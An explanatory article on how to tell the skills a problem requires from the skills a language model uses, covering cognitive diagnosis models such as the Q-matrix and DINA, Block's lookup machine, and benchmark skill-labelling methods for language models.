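# Skills a Task Requires and Skills a Language Model Uses

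## What is the difference between a skill a problem requires and a skill a model uses?

A problem requires a skill if it cannot be solved without that skill. The skills a solver uses to produce a particular answer may be quite different. This distinction matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people often test them with problems labeled with a skill ("multi-step arithmetic", "logical deduction") and take a high score as a sign that the model used that skill. Psychologists and educational testers faced the same difficulty with human test-takers decades earlier.

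A pupil can work out 25 × 16 on paper by long multiplication, adding 25 × 6 = 150 and 25 × 10 = 250 to get 400. Another who notices that 16 is 4 × 4 can regroup the problem as 100 × 4 and finish almost at once. A third may have seen the product often enough to remember it. All three write down 400, so a teacher who sees only the answers cannot tell which method each pupil used.

Real students differ in this way. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025), in *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, had university students solve 24 products of a one-digit and a two-digit number and, after the session, asked how they had solved each. The options included recall, splitting the larger number, rounding it and correcting afterwards, and the standard algorithm. Reported recall ranged from 6% to 45% across groups of problems, and answers reported as recalled came about a second faster. Hope, in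 *Characteristics of unskilled, skilled and highly skilled mental calculators*, counted twelve strategies among 31 school students. Most of the weaker students relied heavily on methods better suited to paper, while the stronger ones tended to choose a method that fit the numbers.

### Terms

An instance is one problem or prompt given to a model, such as 25 × 16. Multiplication as a whole is a task, and a benchmark is a standard set of test problems. A skill is a reusable procedure or body of knowledge that can help solve many different instances. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. For example, *Skill Neologisms* (2026) includes procedures such as arithmetic operations but excludes facts. The wider sense is more useful here because a model can recall a fact instead of carrying out a procedure. A strategy is a complete way of getting from a problem to an answer using one or more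 skills. The regrouping strategy for 25 × 16 combines factoring 16, remembering that four 25s make 100, and multiplying by 4.

A required skill is one that any solver of a stated kind must use to reliably solve an instance and its close variants. The definition specifies the kind of solver because a pupil with a calculator doesn't need to multiply, and it includes variants because a solver could answer any single instance from memory. A possessed skill is one the model can use under some conditions, whether or not it does so on a given instance. An employed skill is one the model used in computing a given output, where the output depended on that use.

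In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) build a mathematical theory on the assumption that every piece of text has a set of skills needed to comprehend it. They define a model's competence on a skill through its success rate on texts that need that skill. The set of skills is a property of the text, and the success rate is an average over many texts, so neither describes what the model did with a particular text.

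Possession of a skill is close to what linguists and psychologists, following Noam Chomsky, call competence, which they contrast with performance, or observable behaviour. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students, one who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires but shows the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. But someone can have a skill and give the right answer without employing the skill. For example, a student who knows algebra may still copy the correct answer from a neighbour.

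For a model to use a skill in a computation, the process must take place in that computation and the output must depend on it. The second condition is easy to overlook. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models (models trained to write out long solutions before answering) do after they first reach an answer to a mathematics problem. The models often went back over the answer, but more than 90% of these reflections left it unchanged. The text after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of what the models wrote and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

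The written solutions did include checking, but whether the answers depended on it is less clear than the 90% suggests, because a check that finds no error would still have mattered if there had been one. A better test is to remove the check. Kang and colleagues did something close to this while preparing training data, when they cut solutions off at an earlier statement of the answer and had the model finish from there. The final answer changed in fewer than 0.5% of cases. They had selected correct solutions that stated the correct answer more than six times, so the figure applies to cases where the model had already settled on an answer.

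A model can also have a skill and fail to use it. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) gave models the steps of long tasks both separately and together in one prompt. Models failed some steps in the combined prompt that they had solved separately, and in many of these cases they had named the wrong family of skill for the step. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the open models answered with random sampling and might have failed the same step on a second try even when it was presented separately.

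A medical example provides weaker evidence. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer-care items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next clinical step but the final decision did not reflect it. The paper treats this as knowledge the model had but did not act on. But mentioning a step is weak evidence of knowing it is correct, because a text that lists several options will often include the right one.

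A person can also use a skill that a problem does not require. Working out 25 × 16 by long multiplication involves carrying a 3 after multiplying 5 by 6, but someone who knows that four 25s make 100 can regroup the problem as 100 × 4 and avoid carrying. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026) reports something similar in models. The project generates training tasks around chosen algorithmic skills, and it found that 1,371 of 1,568 successful solutions, or 87.4%, implemented those skills. That is a good rate for producing training data, but the other 197 solutions succeeded some other way, so those tasks did not strictly require the intended skills.

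### Where the distinction comes from

*Establishing Trustworthiness* (Litschko et al., 2023), a position paper without experiments, draws this distinction for language models as "skills required versus skills employed". It starts from a change in language processing research. Researchers used to divide language into separate tasks and build a dataset and a specialised model for each. A model's score on the dataset then gave a fair idea of how well it would do the task. ChatGPT and similar systems take any request in plain words, including many that no benchmark covers, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well they will handle those requests.

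Litschko and colleagues therefore suggest viewing such a model as a solver of instances. For each instance, one would want to know beforehand which skills it needs, and which skills the model uses when it answers. They tie both to trust, using David Hays's 1979 definition that trust comes from knowing what a system can do and where that ability originates. They write that with complete knowledge of this sort, one could send every instance to the right model.

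They found that existing methods supplied only parts of this knowledge. Linguistic approaches treat skills as cognitive abilities and test for them, for instance with checklists, which measure a model's overall capacity without examining its internals. Other researchers look for regions of a model's parameters associated with particular skills. This may show where a skill resides, but a model can have such a region and not use it on a given prompt. Most of this work had also studied only models trained for a single task.

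Litschko and colleagues were also dissatisfied with methods that focused on the model's inference itself. Some researchers traced predictions back to training examples or explained them with a simpler, readable model. This work often relied on data from the specific task, so it missed what a large model had memorised in its general training. Others had the model write intermediate steps or call outside tools. Litschko and colleagues argue that these techniques operate at the level of the input and miss cases where a model applies its internal knowledge. They add that neural networks tend to take shortcuts and can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

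They propose that models should attribute their outputs to internal knowledge and to the skills used to combine it. Failing that, a transparent second model could accompany the first and explain its inference, at least approximately. But a model's own attribution is another output, and somebody has to check it against the model's internal computation. Three years later, this is still hard to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand of how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

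### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Each layer has two main parts. The attention part contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. After the prompt "25 × 16 =", a head could bring information about the 25 to the position where the answer will begin. The other part, the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately with many small units called neurons. Both parts add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers use and add to. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls it the model's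 central "highway". A single neuron doesn't usually stand for one concept or skill. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. This distinction roughly matches the one between possessed and employed skills. The skills a model possesses are stored in its weights, but a skill it employs on 25 × 16 must affect the activations on that prompt.

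Many models also produce written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. Like any other output, this text consists of tokens. The model takes these tokens as input as it continues, so they can be part of the computation, but they are not a transcript of the activations. "Agent skills" are different from the skills discussed here. They are packages of instructions that AI agents load, such as the short Markdown file that *From Context to Skills* (2026) places before a model's prompt.

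### Why it matters in practice

People who rely on a model want to know how it will do on problems nobody has tried yet, which depends on the skill it used to get other answers right. A solver who did 25 × 16 by long multiplication should manage 47 × 36 as well. The regrouping trick also works for 25 × 28, but not for 47 × 36. Recalling the answer to 25 × 16 works only for that problem. On a test labelled "two-digit multiplication", all three methods earn the same mark for 25 × 16.

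Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, warn that a model that gets 47 × 36 right may fail on 89 × 67. Such failures look rare in their own data. Their fitted curves put every model's accuracy above 98% on problems of that size typed as numerals, so a two-digit test would hardly distinguish models that differ on longer numbers. Balter and colleagues measure difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, which gives 16 for 47 × 36. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50% at a difficulty of about 53, roughly a three-digit number times a four-digit one. Qwen3-VL-235B's fell to 50% at about 74, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's began to fall only at around 360, on ten-digit numbers.

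Part of the gap may come from how reliably each model carries out its steps rather than which steps it takes. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote at least ten times as much as the others. To see which method a model favors, Balter and colleagues measured the probability that two Qwen models assigned to opening words describing three methods: column multiplication, splitting a factor into parts, and rounding with a correction. Splitting had the highest probability in both models, though only narrowly for the smaller model on typed problems. They note that this measures how well a description of a method fits the model's continuations and does not directly reveal its internal algorithm.

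*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) cites an older finding that models do better at arithmetic on numbers that occur often in their training text, and concludes that they reproduce memorised sequences without mastering the operations. The correlation fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if models had learned a real procedure and practised it more on frequent numbers. On pairs of numbers a model has hardly ever seen, it should fail almost every time if it relies on memory, but make only somewhat more errors than usual if it has learned a procedure.

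## When does a problem require a skill?

The problem 25 × 16 requires no particular skill on its own, because a solver can remember that the answer is 400. The same is true of any single problem with a fixed answer, however hard the answer was to work out. Anyone who claims that a problem requires multiplication has to specify which similar problems the solver must also get right, and how much the solver can store and compute.

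### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block described a machine that could respond sensibly to anything using only stored answers, but would have no intelligence.

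People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which one party's replies are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The judge answers, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It could continue this way for the whole hour, on any subject. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

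Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disagrees, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows its lack of intelligence. Whichever view is right, if a solver can have unlimited memory, no finite set of questions requires any particular skill, even if the set covers every conversation that fits into an hour.

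Nobody could build the machine. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At about 100 sentences an hour, that gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that such a table would need about 10⁴⁰⁰ bits of storage, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. Block argued that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. But people who label test problems with skills want to know how actual pupils or models solve them, and there the size of the table matters a great deal.

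*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) asks how fast the resources needed to pass the Turing test grow as the conversation gets longer. A lookup table grows exponentially, because each further sentence multiplies the number of entries. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque considers a much simpler task, adding numbers, and argues that even there nobody could produce the right behaviour without the appropriate mental qualities. A table of sums for all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries. A table for all lists of twenty such numbers would need about 10²⁰⁰, which is too many to store, so a person or machine that can add any such list must be breaking the sum into smaller steps.

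Block anticipated the appeal to limited resources and gave two replies. The first is that a limit on resources is a condition on the internal process, so anyone who adds it no longer defines intelligence by behaviour alone. This is no problem for a definition of required skills, which is already about the process. The second reply is more of a problem for that definition. Block imagined a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It might keep going for a year on the same equipment, without any exponential growth, yet in Block's view it would only be computing trajectories. Limits on memory and time can therefore rule out a giant table, but they don't guarantee that the remaining method is the one the test's designer had in mind.

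### A working definition

Applying the earlier definition of a required skill requires making three of its terms precise. The "stated kind" of solver needs limits on memory and time, and the "close variants" need to be a definite set of problems. "Reliably" needs a number, such as 95% of the set, because a solver that only has to get half the problems right can often skip the hard ones.

We can try the definition on a small problem. "Pencils come in boxes of 24. Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 17 pencils. How many does she have left?" A test author would probably label it "multiplication, subtraction", since 3 × 24 = 72 and 72 − 17 = 55.

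On its own, the problem requires only that the solver produce "55". If each of the three numbers can be any two-digit number, there are 90 × 90 × 90 = 729,000 versions. No pupil will memorise all the answers, so a pupil can't rely on recall alone. But a small computer file could hold them all, and a language model with billions of weights may have room for many of them. With ten-digit numbers, there are about 7 × 10²⁹ versions, too many for any person or computer to store the answers. Each extra digit in all three numbers makes the table of answers a thousand times longer but adds only some extra steps for a pupil working on paper.

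People still use recall when the table becomes too large to memorise, though. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that the multiplication tables children learn by heart are lookup tables, and that a child who had memorised all two- and three-digit products wouldn't need to solve such problems. Even a pupil doing long multiplication recalls 7 × 4. The larger set of variants requires some procedure for combining remembered facts.

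Pupils can solve the problem of Mia's 3 boxes without multiplication. They can add 24 + 24 + 24 and then subtract 17, or take the 17 pencils out of one box, which leaves 7, and add the two full boxes to get 55. Repeated addition also works for 87 boxes, but it would take too long in a timed test. Pupils taking such a test therefore need multiplication once the numbers are large enough. They still don't need long multiplication, because splitting 87 into 80 and 7 and multiplying each part works just as well. In general, the more narrowly someone describes a skill, the more likely a solver can do without it.

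Whether the problem requires reading also depends on the choice of variants. If every version tells the same story with new numbers, a solver can multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third without understanding the story. This method fails if in some versions Mia finds 17 pencils, or the story mentions what a box costs. To claim that the problem requires comprehension, a test author has to include versions that a solver would get wrong without it.

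Under this definition, if two methods both work on every variant and have no skill in common, the set of variants requires none of the skills in either method. The solver needs only one method or the other. Educational testers encountered a milder form of this with fractions.

### The Q-matrix and the DINA model

Cognitive diagnosis models are statistical models used in educational testing to estimate which skills each student has mastered. The tester must first draw up a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each test item and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the tester assumes that the item requires the skill, and 0 if not. Researchers have since built such tables for language models.

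In *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation* (2009), de la Torre explains a widely used example in which 2,144 middle school students answered 15 fraction problems. The Q-matrix has five skills: subtracting basic fractions, simplifying, separating a whole number from a fraction, borrowing one from a whole number, and converting a whole number to a fraction. One problem is 7 3/5 − 4/5. Since 4/5 is larger than 3/5, a student can borrow one from the 7 and calculate 6 8/5 − 4/5 = 6 4/5. This requires the first, third and fourth skills, so the problem's row in the Q-matrix is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0).

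The DINA model connects this row to the student's answer. Its name stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", and the "and" means that a student needs all the listed skills. The model first computes whether the student has them:

η = Π αₖ^(qₖ)

Here k numbers the skills, and Π is the product of the terms for all of them. αₖ is 1 if the student has mastered skill k and 0 if not, while qₖ is the entry for skill k in the item's row of the Q-matrix. Anything to the power 0 counts as 1, so skills that the item doesn't require don't affect the product. A student who has mastered everything except borrowing has the skills (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). For 7 3/5 − 4/5, the borrowing term is 0¹ = 0, so η = 0. A student who lacks only simplifying gets η = 1 on the same item, because the simplifying term is 0⁰ = 1.

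The "noisy" part allows for mistakes and lucky answers:

P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

P(correct) is the probability of a right answer. The slip rate s is the probability that a student with all the required skills gets the item wrong, and the guess rate g is the probability that a student who lacks at least one of them gets it right. The formula reduces to 1 − s when η = 1 and to g when η = 0. For the item 7 3/5 − 4/5, de la Torre estimated s at 0.13 and g at 0.03, so students with the three required skills get it right about 87% of the time, and other students about 3%.

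Judging by those numbers, the Q-matrix row describes what the item requires very well. As de la Torre notes, a "guess" is any correct answer from a student who lacks a listed skill, even if the student solved the item systematically by a method that the Q-matrix leaves out. The low guess rate therefore suggests that few students without the borrowing skills had another method that worked. It doesn't show how many students had the borrowing skills but used a different method, because the model attributes their correct answers to mastery.

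The model is still in common use. *Interpreting Learning Under Competing Models* (2026), a paper on tracking students' learning over time, uses it partly because it is easy to interpret when an item is assumed to require every skill in its row. Being easy to interpret does not show that this assumption is true.

### Items with more than one solution

There is another ordinary way to do 7 3/5 − 4/5. A student can convert 7 3/5 to 38/5, subtract 4/5 to get 34/5, and turn that back into 6 4/5. No borrowing is involved. To deal with such cases, de la Torre and Douglas (2008), in *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*, extended the DINA model to several strategies. They added two skills to the list and gave each strategy its own Q-matrix. For 7 3/5 − 4/5 the two rows look like this:

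| Skill | Borrowing | Converting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subtracting basic fractions | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Simplifying | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Separating whole number from fraction | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Borrowing one from the whole number | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Converting a whole number to a fraction | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Converting a mixed number to a fraction | 0 | 1 |
| 7. Column borrowing in subtraction | 0 | 0 |

Only the subtraction of basic fractions appears in both columns. If these were the only two strategies, it would be the only listed skill the item requires. But a Q-matrix can only cover the strategies its creators thought of, and a student could also count up from 4/5, adding 1/5 to reach 1 and then 6 3/5 to reach 7 3/5, which makes 6 4/5 in all. This strategy uses addition, which neither column includes.

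The extended model computes η separately for each strategy and keeps the larger value:

η = max(η₁, η₂)

A student therefore counts as able to solve the item if they have all the skills for at least one strategy. The rest of the formula stays the same. If a student has the skills for both strategies, η₁ and η₂ are both 1, and their maximum does not show which strategy the student chose. De la Torre and Douglas say that their model does not estimate this choice. They also point out that it treats a strategy as a set of skills and ignores their order. In Mia's problem, a student who subtracts first and one who subtracts last could therefore count as using the same strategy. *Modeling Multiple Problem-Solving Strategies and Strategy Shift in Cognitive Diagnosis for Growth*, a dissertation, makes the related criticism that conventional diagnosis models seldom distinguish skills from strategies.

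De la Torre and Douglas fitted three models to the answers of the 2,144 students: a one-strategy version of DINA, a two-strategy version, and NIDA, in which students slip or guess on individual steps of an item. The one-strategy version did slightly better than the two-strategy version, and NIDA fitted poorly. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, one-strategy DINA scored 41,873, two-strategy DINA 41,889, and NIDA 42,677.

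The second strategy made a clear difference on only one item, 2 − 1/3, where the estimated guess rate fell from 0.17 to 0.06. Perhaps some students had changed the 2 into 6/3 and subtracted, and the one-strategy model had counted them as lucky guessers. When de la Torre and Douglas simulated students with two strategies and fitted the one-strategy model to their answers, many guess rates came out too high. But they also offer another explanation for 2 − 1/3, that the original Q-matrix listed a skill the item doesn't need. The scores fit either explanation, because a student who lacked that skill but used the intended strategy would also look like a guesser.

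The list of skills can also be too short. For 3/4 − 3/8, the Q-matrix lists only the subtraction of basic fractions, although this is the only item that requires a common denominator. Both DINA versions fitted the item badly. In this case the labeling mistake was visible in the data, because the missing skill affected which students got the item right.

De la Torre and Douglas say the comparison could mean that the students mostly used one strategy, but they also suspect one of their own assumptions. Their two-strategy model uses the same slip and guess rates for both strategies, as if borrowing and converting were equally easy to carry out. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Multiple Strategic Problem Solving Behaviors in Educational Psychology Research*, dropped this assumption and gave each strategy its own rates on each item. They tested the new model on the answers of 528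 students to 15 fraction problems. On another measure of fit, where lower is better, it scored 6,652 and the older two-strategy model scored 7,306, but plain DINA fitted better than both, with 5,941.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the students by strategy, and classified 432 as using the first and 96 as using the second. These counts don't show what the students did on each problem, because the model assigns each student one strategy for the whole test, whereas psychologists such as Robert Siegler have found that people switch strategies from one problem to the next. The model also fitted these answers less well than one without the second strategy.

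Other models let the choice of strategy vary by item. *Cognitive diagnosis models for multiple strategies* (2019) offers several rules for how students might choose, including one in which they always take the strategy most likely to succeed. Its software, which Ma documents in *Estimating multiple-strategy cognitive diagnosis models*, gives the probability of each strategy on each item for students with the same set of skills. This comes closer to measuring the skills students use, but it describes a group. If borrowing has a probability of 0.7 for a group, a particular student in it may still have converted.

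### From a correct answer to mastery

A small calculation shows how much an unlisted strategy can matter. Suppose that 50 of 100 students have mastered the borrowing strategy. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, 45 of the 50 masters get 7 3/5 − 4/5 right, and so do 10 of the other 50 students. A correct answer therefore raises the probability that a student has mastered the strategy from 0.5 to 45/55, or about 0.82.

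Now suppose that 60% of the non-masters, or 30 students, can convert to 38/5 − 4/5 and that this works 90% of the time. Then 27 of them get the item right. The other 20 non-masters guess as before, and 4 of them succeed. Non-masters now give 31 correct answers and masters give 45, so the probability of mastery after a correct answer is now only 45/76, or 0.59.

More items of the same kind hardly help. Students who convert get 90% of them right, as the masters do, so a long run of correct answers rules out only the guessers. That leaves 50 masters and 30 converters, so the probability of mastery can't rise above 50/80, or 0.625. A better test would include items on which students who convert are likely to make mistakes. In 4,127 3/5 − 4/5, for instance, borrowing is as easy as before, but converting means working with 20,638/5.

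Both 0.82 and 0.59 are probabilities that the student has mastered borrowing. In the terms used for language models, they concern a skill the student possesses, and neither is the probability that the student borrowed on this item. Students who have mastered borrowing may also know how to convert. If half of them convert here, with the same 90% success rate, then on average only 22.5 of the 76 correct answers come from borrowing, or about 30%. If nine in ten of them convert, only about 6% do. The probability of mastery is 0.59 in both cases, and every expected score is also unchanged, so we cannot tell from right and wrong answers to this item how many of these students borrowed.

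## How are required skills labelled, and what do the labels measure?

A teacher can fill in a Q-matrix for 15 fraction problems by hand. Benchmarks for language models contain thousands of problems, on subjects from organic chemistry to constitutional law, so researchers now have language models write most of the labels. Some methods take the labels from a worked solution and others from the question alone. The labels help researchers compare and choose models, but they describe the problems, not how the models solve them.

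### Labels from a written solution

In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to solve each problem in steps, using one skill per step and naming that skill at several levels of detail. Their conference poster gives the example of a question that shows two notes on a staff and asks whether the interval between them is perfect, major, minor or diminished. GPT-4o recognised the treble clef, read the notes as B and E, and then used music theory to find the interval. It gave the second step several labels, including "visual recognition", "note identification" and "pitch recognition".

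All the questions that share a label form a "skill-slice", and a model's accuracy on the slice is used to measure the skill. Moayeri and colleagues labelled about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, 11 of which include images. After they merged near-duplicate names, 332 skills had slices of at least 100 questions. Models with similar overall accuracy can differ widely on individual slices. Three leading models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other, but Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

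To check GPT-4o's skill labels, Moayeri and colleagues mixed each question's labels with an equal number of randomly chosen skills and asked three other models which were relevant. The models accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels and few of the random skills. In a smaller check by people, covering 640 skills, the acceptance rate was 95.7%.

The labels held up about equally well on questions that GPT-4o got wrong. In its solution to the interval question, GPT-4o misread the notes B flat and C as B and E, which always form a perfect interval, something B flat and C cannot do. "Note identification" is still a sensible label for the question, since a person would normally identify the notes before naming the interval.

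Most slices mix several skills, so a model might do badly on "note identification" because it knows little music theory. Moayeri and colleagues therefore turned single steps into separate probe questions, such as "What are the notes?" They generated 20 probes for each of 60 skills, collected five answers per probe from each model, and counted how often a model contradicted itself. Models contradicted themselves more on skills where their slice accuracy was low (correlation −0.675). Counting contradictions doesn't detect a model that repeats the same wrong answer. The probes also test whether a model has a skill rather than whether it uses it, since a model that can read the notes may not do so when the question is about the interval.

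The slices can also help choose a model for a new question. Moayeri and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the slices a question belonged to, gave small, specific slices more weight, and sent the question to the model with the best average. This raised accuracy by about 3% across the 12 benchmarks, though GPT-4o alone did better on five of them. On MMLU-Pro, a text-only benchmark of exam questions, the method reached 62.9%, while each of the three models alone scored between 56.1% and 59.5%.

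The labelling does not examine the scored models' computation. GPT-4o wrote the labelled solutions at length, whereas the models under test, including GPT-4o itself, had instructions to be concise and, on multiple-choice questions, to give only a letter. Moayeri and colleagues say they use the solutions to annotate data, not to analyse the model that wrote them. But they also explain the overlap between benchmarks by writing that "models re-use skills in diverse contexts". They observed only that GPT-4o's labels recur across benchmarks, which would happen even if the scored models solved each benchmark in a different way.

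### Labels from the question alone

In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) label questions without using written solutions. They give GPT-4o-mini a question's text and the names of its benchmark and subtask, and ask for two to four specific skills. The prompt rules out labels like "problem solving" that would fit almost anything. GPT-4o-mini produced 13,276 different phrases for 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. Arda and colleagues turn each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings, and group the phrases into 100 clusters, each of which counts as one skill. A question's row in the Q-matrix has a 1 for every cluster that contains at least one of the question's phrases.

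They then fit a neural diagnosis model to the answers of 3,811 language models:

P(correct) = σ(f(α(θ − d) ⊙ q))

θ lists a language model's estimated mastery of each skill, and d lists the question's difficulty on each skill, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The list q is the question's row in the Q-matrix, and ⊙ multiplies lists entry by entry, so skills marked 0 in q have no effect. α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function f is a small neural network, and σ turns its output into a probability.

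Suppose there are only three skills, with θ = (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), d = (0.6, 0.7, 0.6), q = (1, 0, 1) and α = 0.5. The network then receives (0.1, 0, −0.05). The first value is positive because the model's mastery of that skill is slightly above the question's difficulty, and the third is negative because its mastery is slightly below. The second is zero because the question isn't labelled as requiring that skill. Because f has no negative weights, higher mastery never lowers the predicted probability.

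Unlike DINA, this formula doesn't assume that a solver needs every listed skill. That assumption roughly holds for a puzzle about people trading books, which is labelled with two skills, tracking events and tracking trades. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, while models with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which skill they had. The assumption fails for an instruction-following question labelled "word count constraints" and "Urdu dialogue adaptation". Models with only the word-count skill got it right 97% of the time, compared with 93% for models with both. The Q-matrix marks the Urdu skill as required, but models that scored low on that skill still did well on the question.

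Arda and colleagues tested the estimates on questions they had kept out of the fitting. For each language model, they averaged the predicted probabilities and compared the average with the model's actual score. The correlation across models was 0.989. IRTNet, an older method that describes each model with hundreds of numbers that have no assigned meaning, reached 0.993. Within each benchmark, SkillEval had the higher correlation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it reached 0.977 and IRTNet reached 0.852.

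IRTNet was better than SkillEval at predicting whether individual answers to unseen questions would be right, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.72. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Naming the skills makes the estimates reproducible. When Arda and colleagues repeated the training, a skill's estimates correlated at 0.96 between runs. IRTNet's numbers were almost uncorrelated between runs, and their correlation reached at most 0.43 after the runs were rotated to match. SkillEval also used its estimates to send each question to the cheapest model likely to get it right, which matched the strongest single model at a quarter of the computing cost.

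### Labels revised by the models' answers

In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) use language models' answers to correct the skill labels. They embed 903 hard MATH problems, each with its reference solution, and sort them into 28 groups of similar text. Each group stands for one skill, so every problem starts with a single label. They then fit the DINA model to the answers of 2,765 language models and let the fitting change the Q-matrix, starting from 90% confidence in each original entry.

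Some changes are reasonable. One problem asks for the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Its original label was "range of functions", and the fitting added "solve equations", which makes sense because the reference solution ends with the equation (x² − 16)² = 0.

Another change is harder to accept. The problem is to find all values of a + b for which x² + ax + b = 0 and ax² + bx + 1 = 0 have a root in common. The fitting replaced a label about complex numbers with "solve equations" and "range of functions". Liu and colleagues defend this by saying that the problem needs no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But any common root r must satisfy r³ = 1. The real root r = 1 gives a + b = −1, and the two non-real roots give a + b = 2, which a solver who considers only real roots will miss. The fitting favours labels that match which models got the problem right,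 and those labels may not name the skills the problem requires.

The fit is also much looser than for the fraction problems. On average, models with all the listed skills had a 53% chance of solving a problem, and models missing at least one had a 15% chance.

### What people check when they check a label

The SkillEval study came closest to testing what a question requires. Three annotators with engineering degrees judged, for 780 pairs of a skill and a question, whether answering the question required the skill. A majority said yes for 652 pairs (83.6%). In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to match school mathematics questions to New York State's learning standards. They checked 400 of the matches and confirmed 317 (79.3%). People reading the questions therefore judged roughly one label in five or six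 to be wrong.

An accepted label isn't necessarily a required skill in the strict sense either. Someone who reads a question probably thinks of the usual way to solve it, and would accept "borrowing" for 7 3/5 − 4/5 even though a student can convert 7 3/5 to an improper fraction instead. The decoys in the skill-slices check don't help with this, because a random skill from another subject is much easier to reject than a skill that only one of several methods uses. The annotators also didn't look for skills missing from the list.

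Arda and colleagues found that the labels change when the labelling model sees a solution. They had the model label 2,470 mathematics and science questions with and without the reference solution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording between the two sets of labels was 0.37, compared with 0.73 between two runs without the solution. A second model, asked which labels were better, showed no overall preference. So two quite different lists can look equally good for the same question, perhaps because the question allows several methods, or because people can describe one method in several ways.

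Clustering also introduces errors. One of the 451 questions in SkillEval's "quadratic formula" cluster is to find the greatest value of (a + b)/a when a lies between −6 and −2 and b between 3 and 5. The expression equals 1 + b/a, which is greatest at a = −6 and b = 3, so the answer is 1/2, and finding it doesn't require the quadratic formula. The annotators saw revised skill names, so they may not have judged this one.

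### Why labels can predict answers without matching the method

Prediction tests whether a model's successes cluster by label. All the methods above use two tables, one recording which questions each model answered correctly and one listing each question's labels. Like the students who could either borrow or convert, a model could reach the same answers by a different method. Both tables would stay the same, and so would any estimate, prediction or routing decision based on them. The probe questions only add more answers to the first table.

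The labels can predict well as long as the models' successes vary with them. Questions labelled "applying constitutional law" share a vocabulary and a format, and many may come from the same kind of exam. A model trained on many old law exams could do well on these questions by applying the law or by recognising the questions. Either way, it makes sense to send it more questions of that kind.

Labels can also predict whether a model will answer correctly by separating easy topics from hard ones. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) labelled questions with 35 mathematical abilities and predicted 41 models' answers to unseen questions, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.89 within benchmarks. The three comparison methods scored about 0.5. Two of them gave a model the same chance of success on every unseen question and the third guessed at random, so any labels that tracked difficulty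 would have beaten them.

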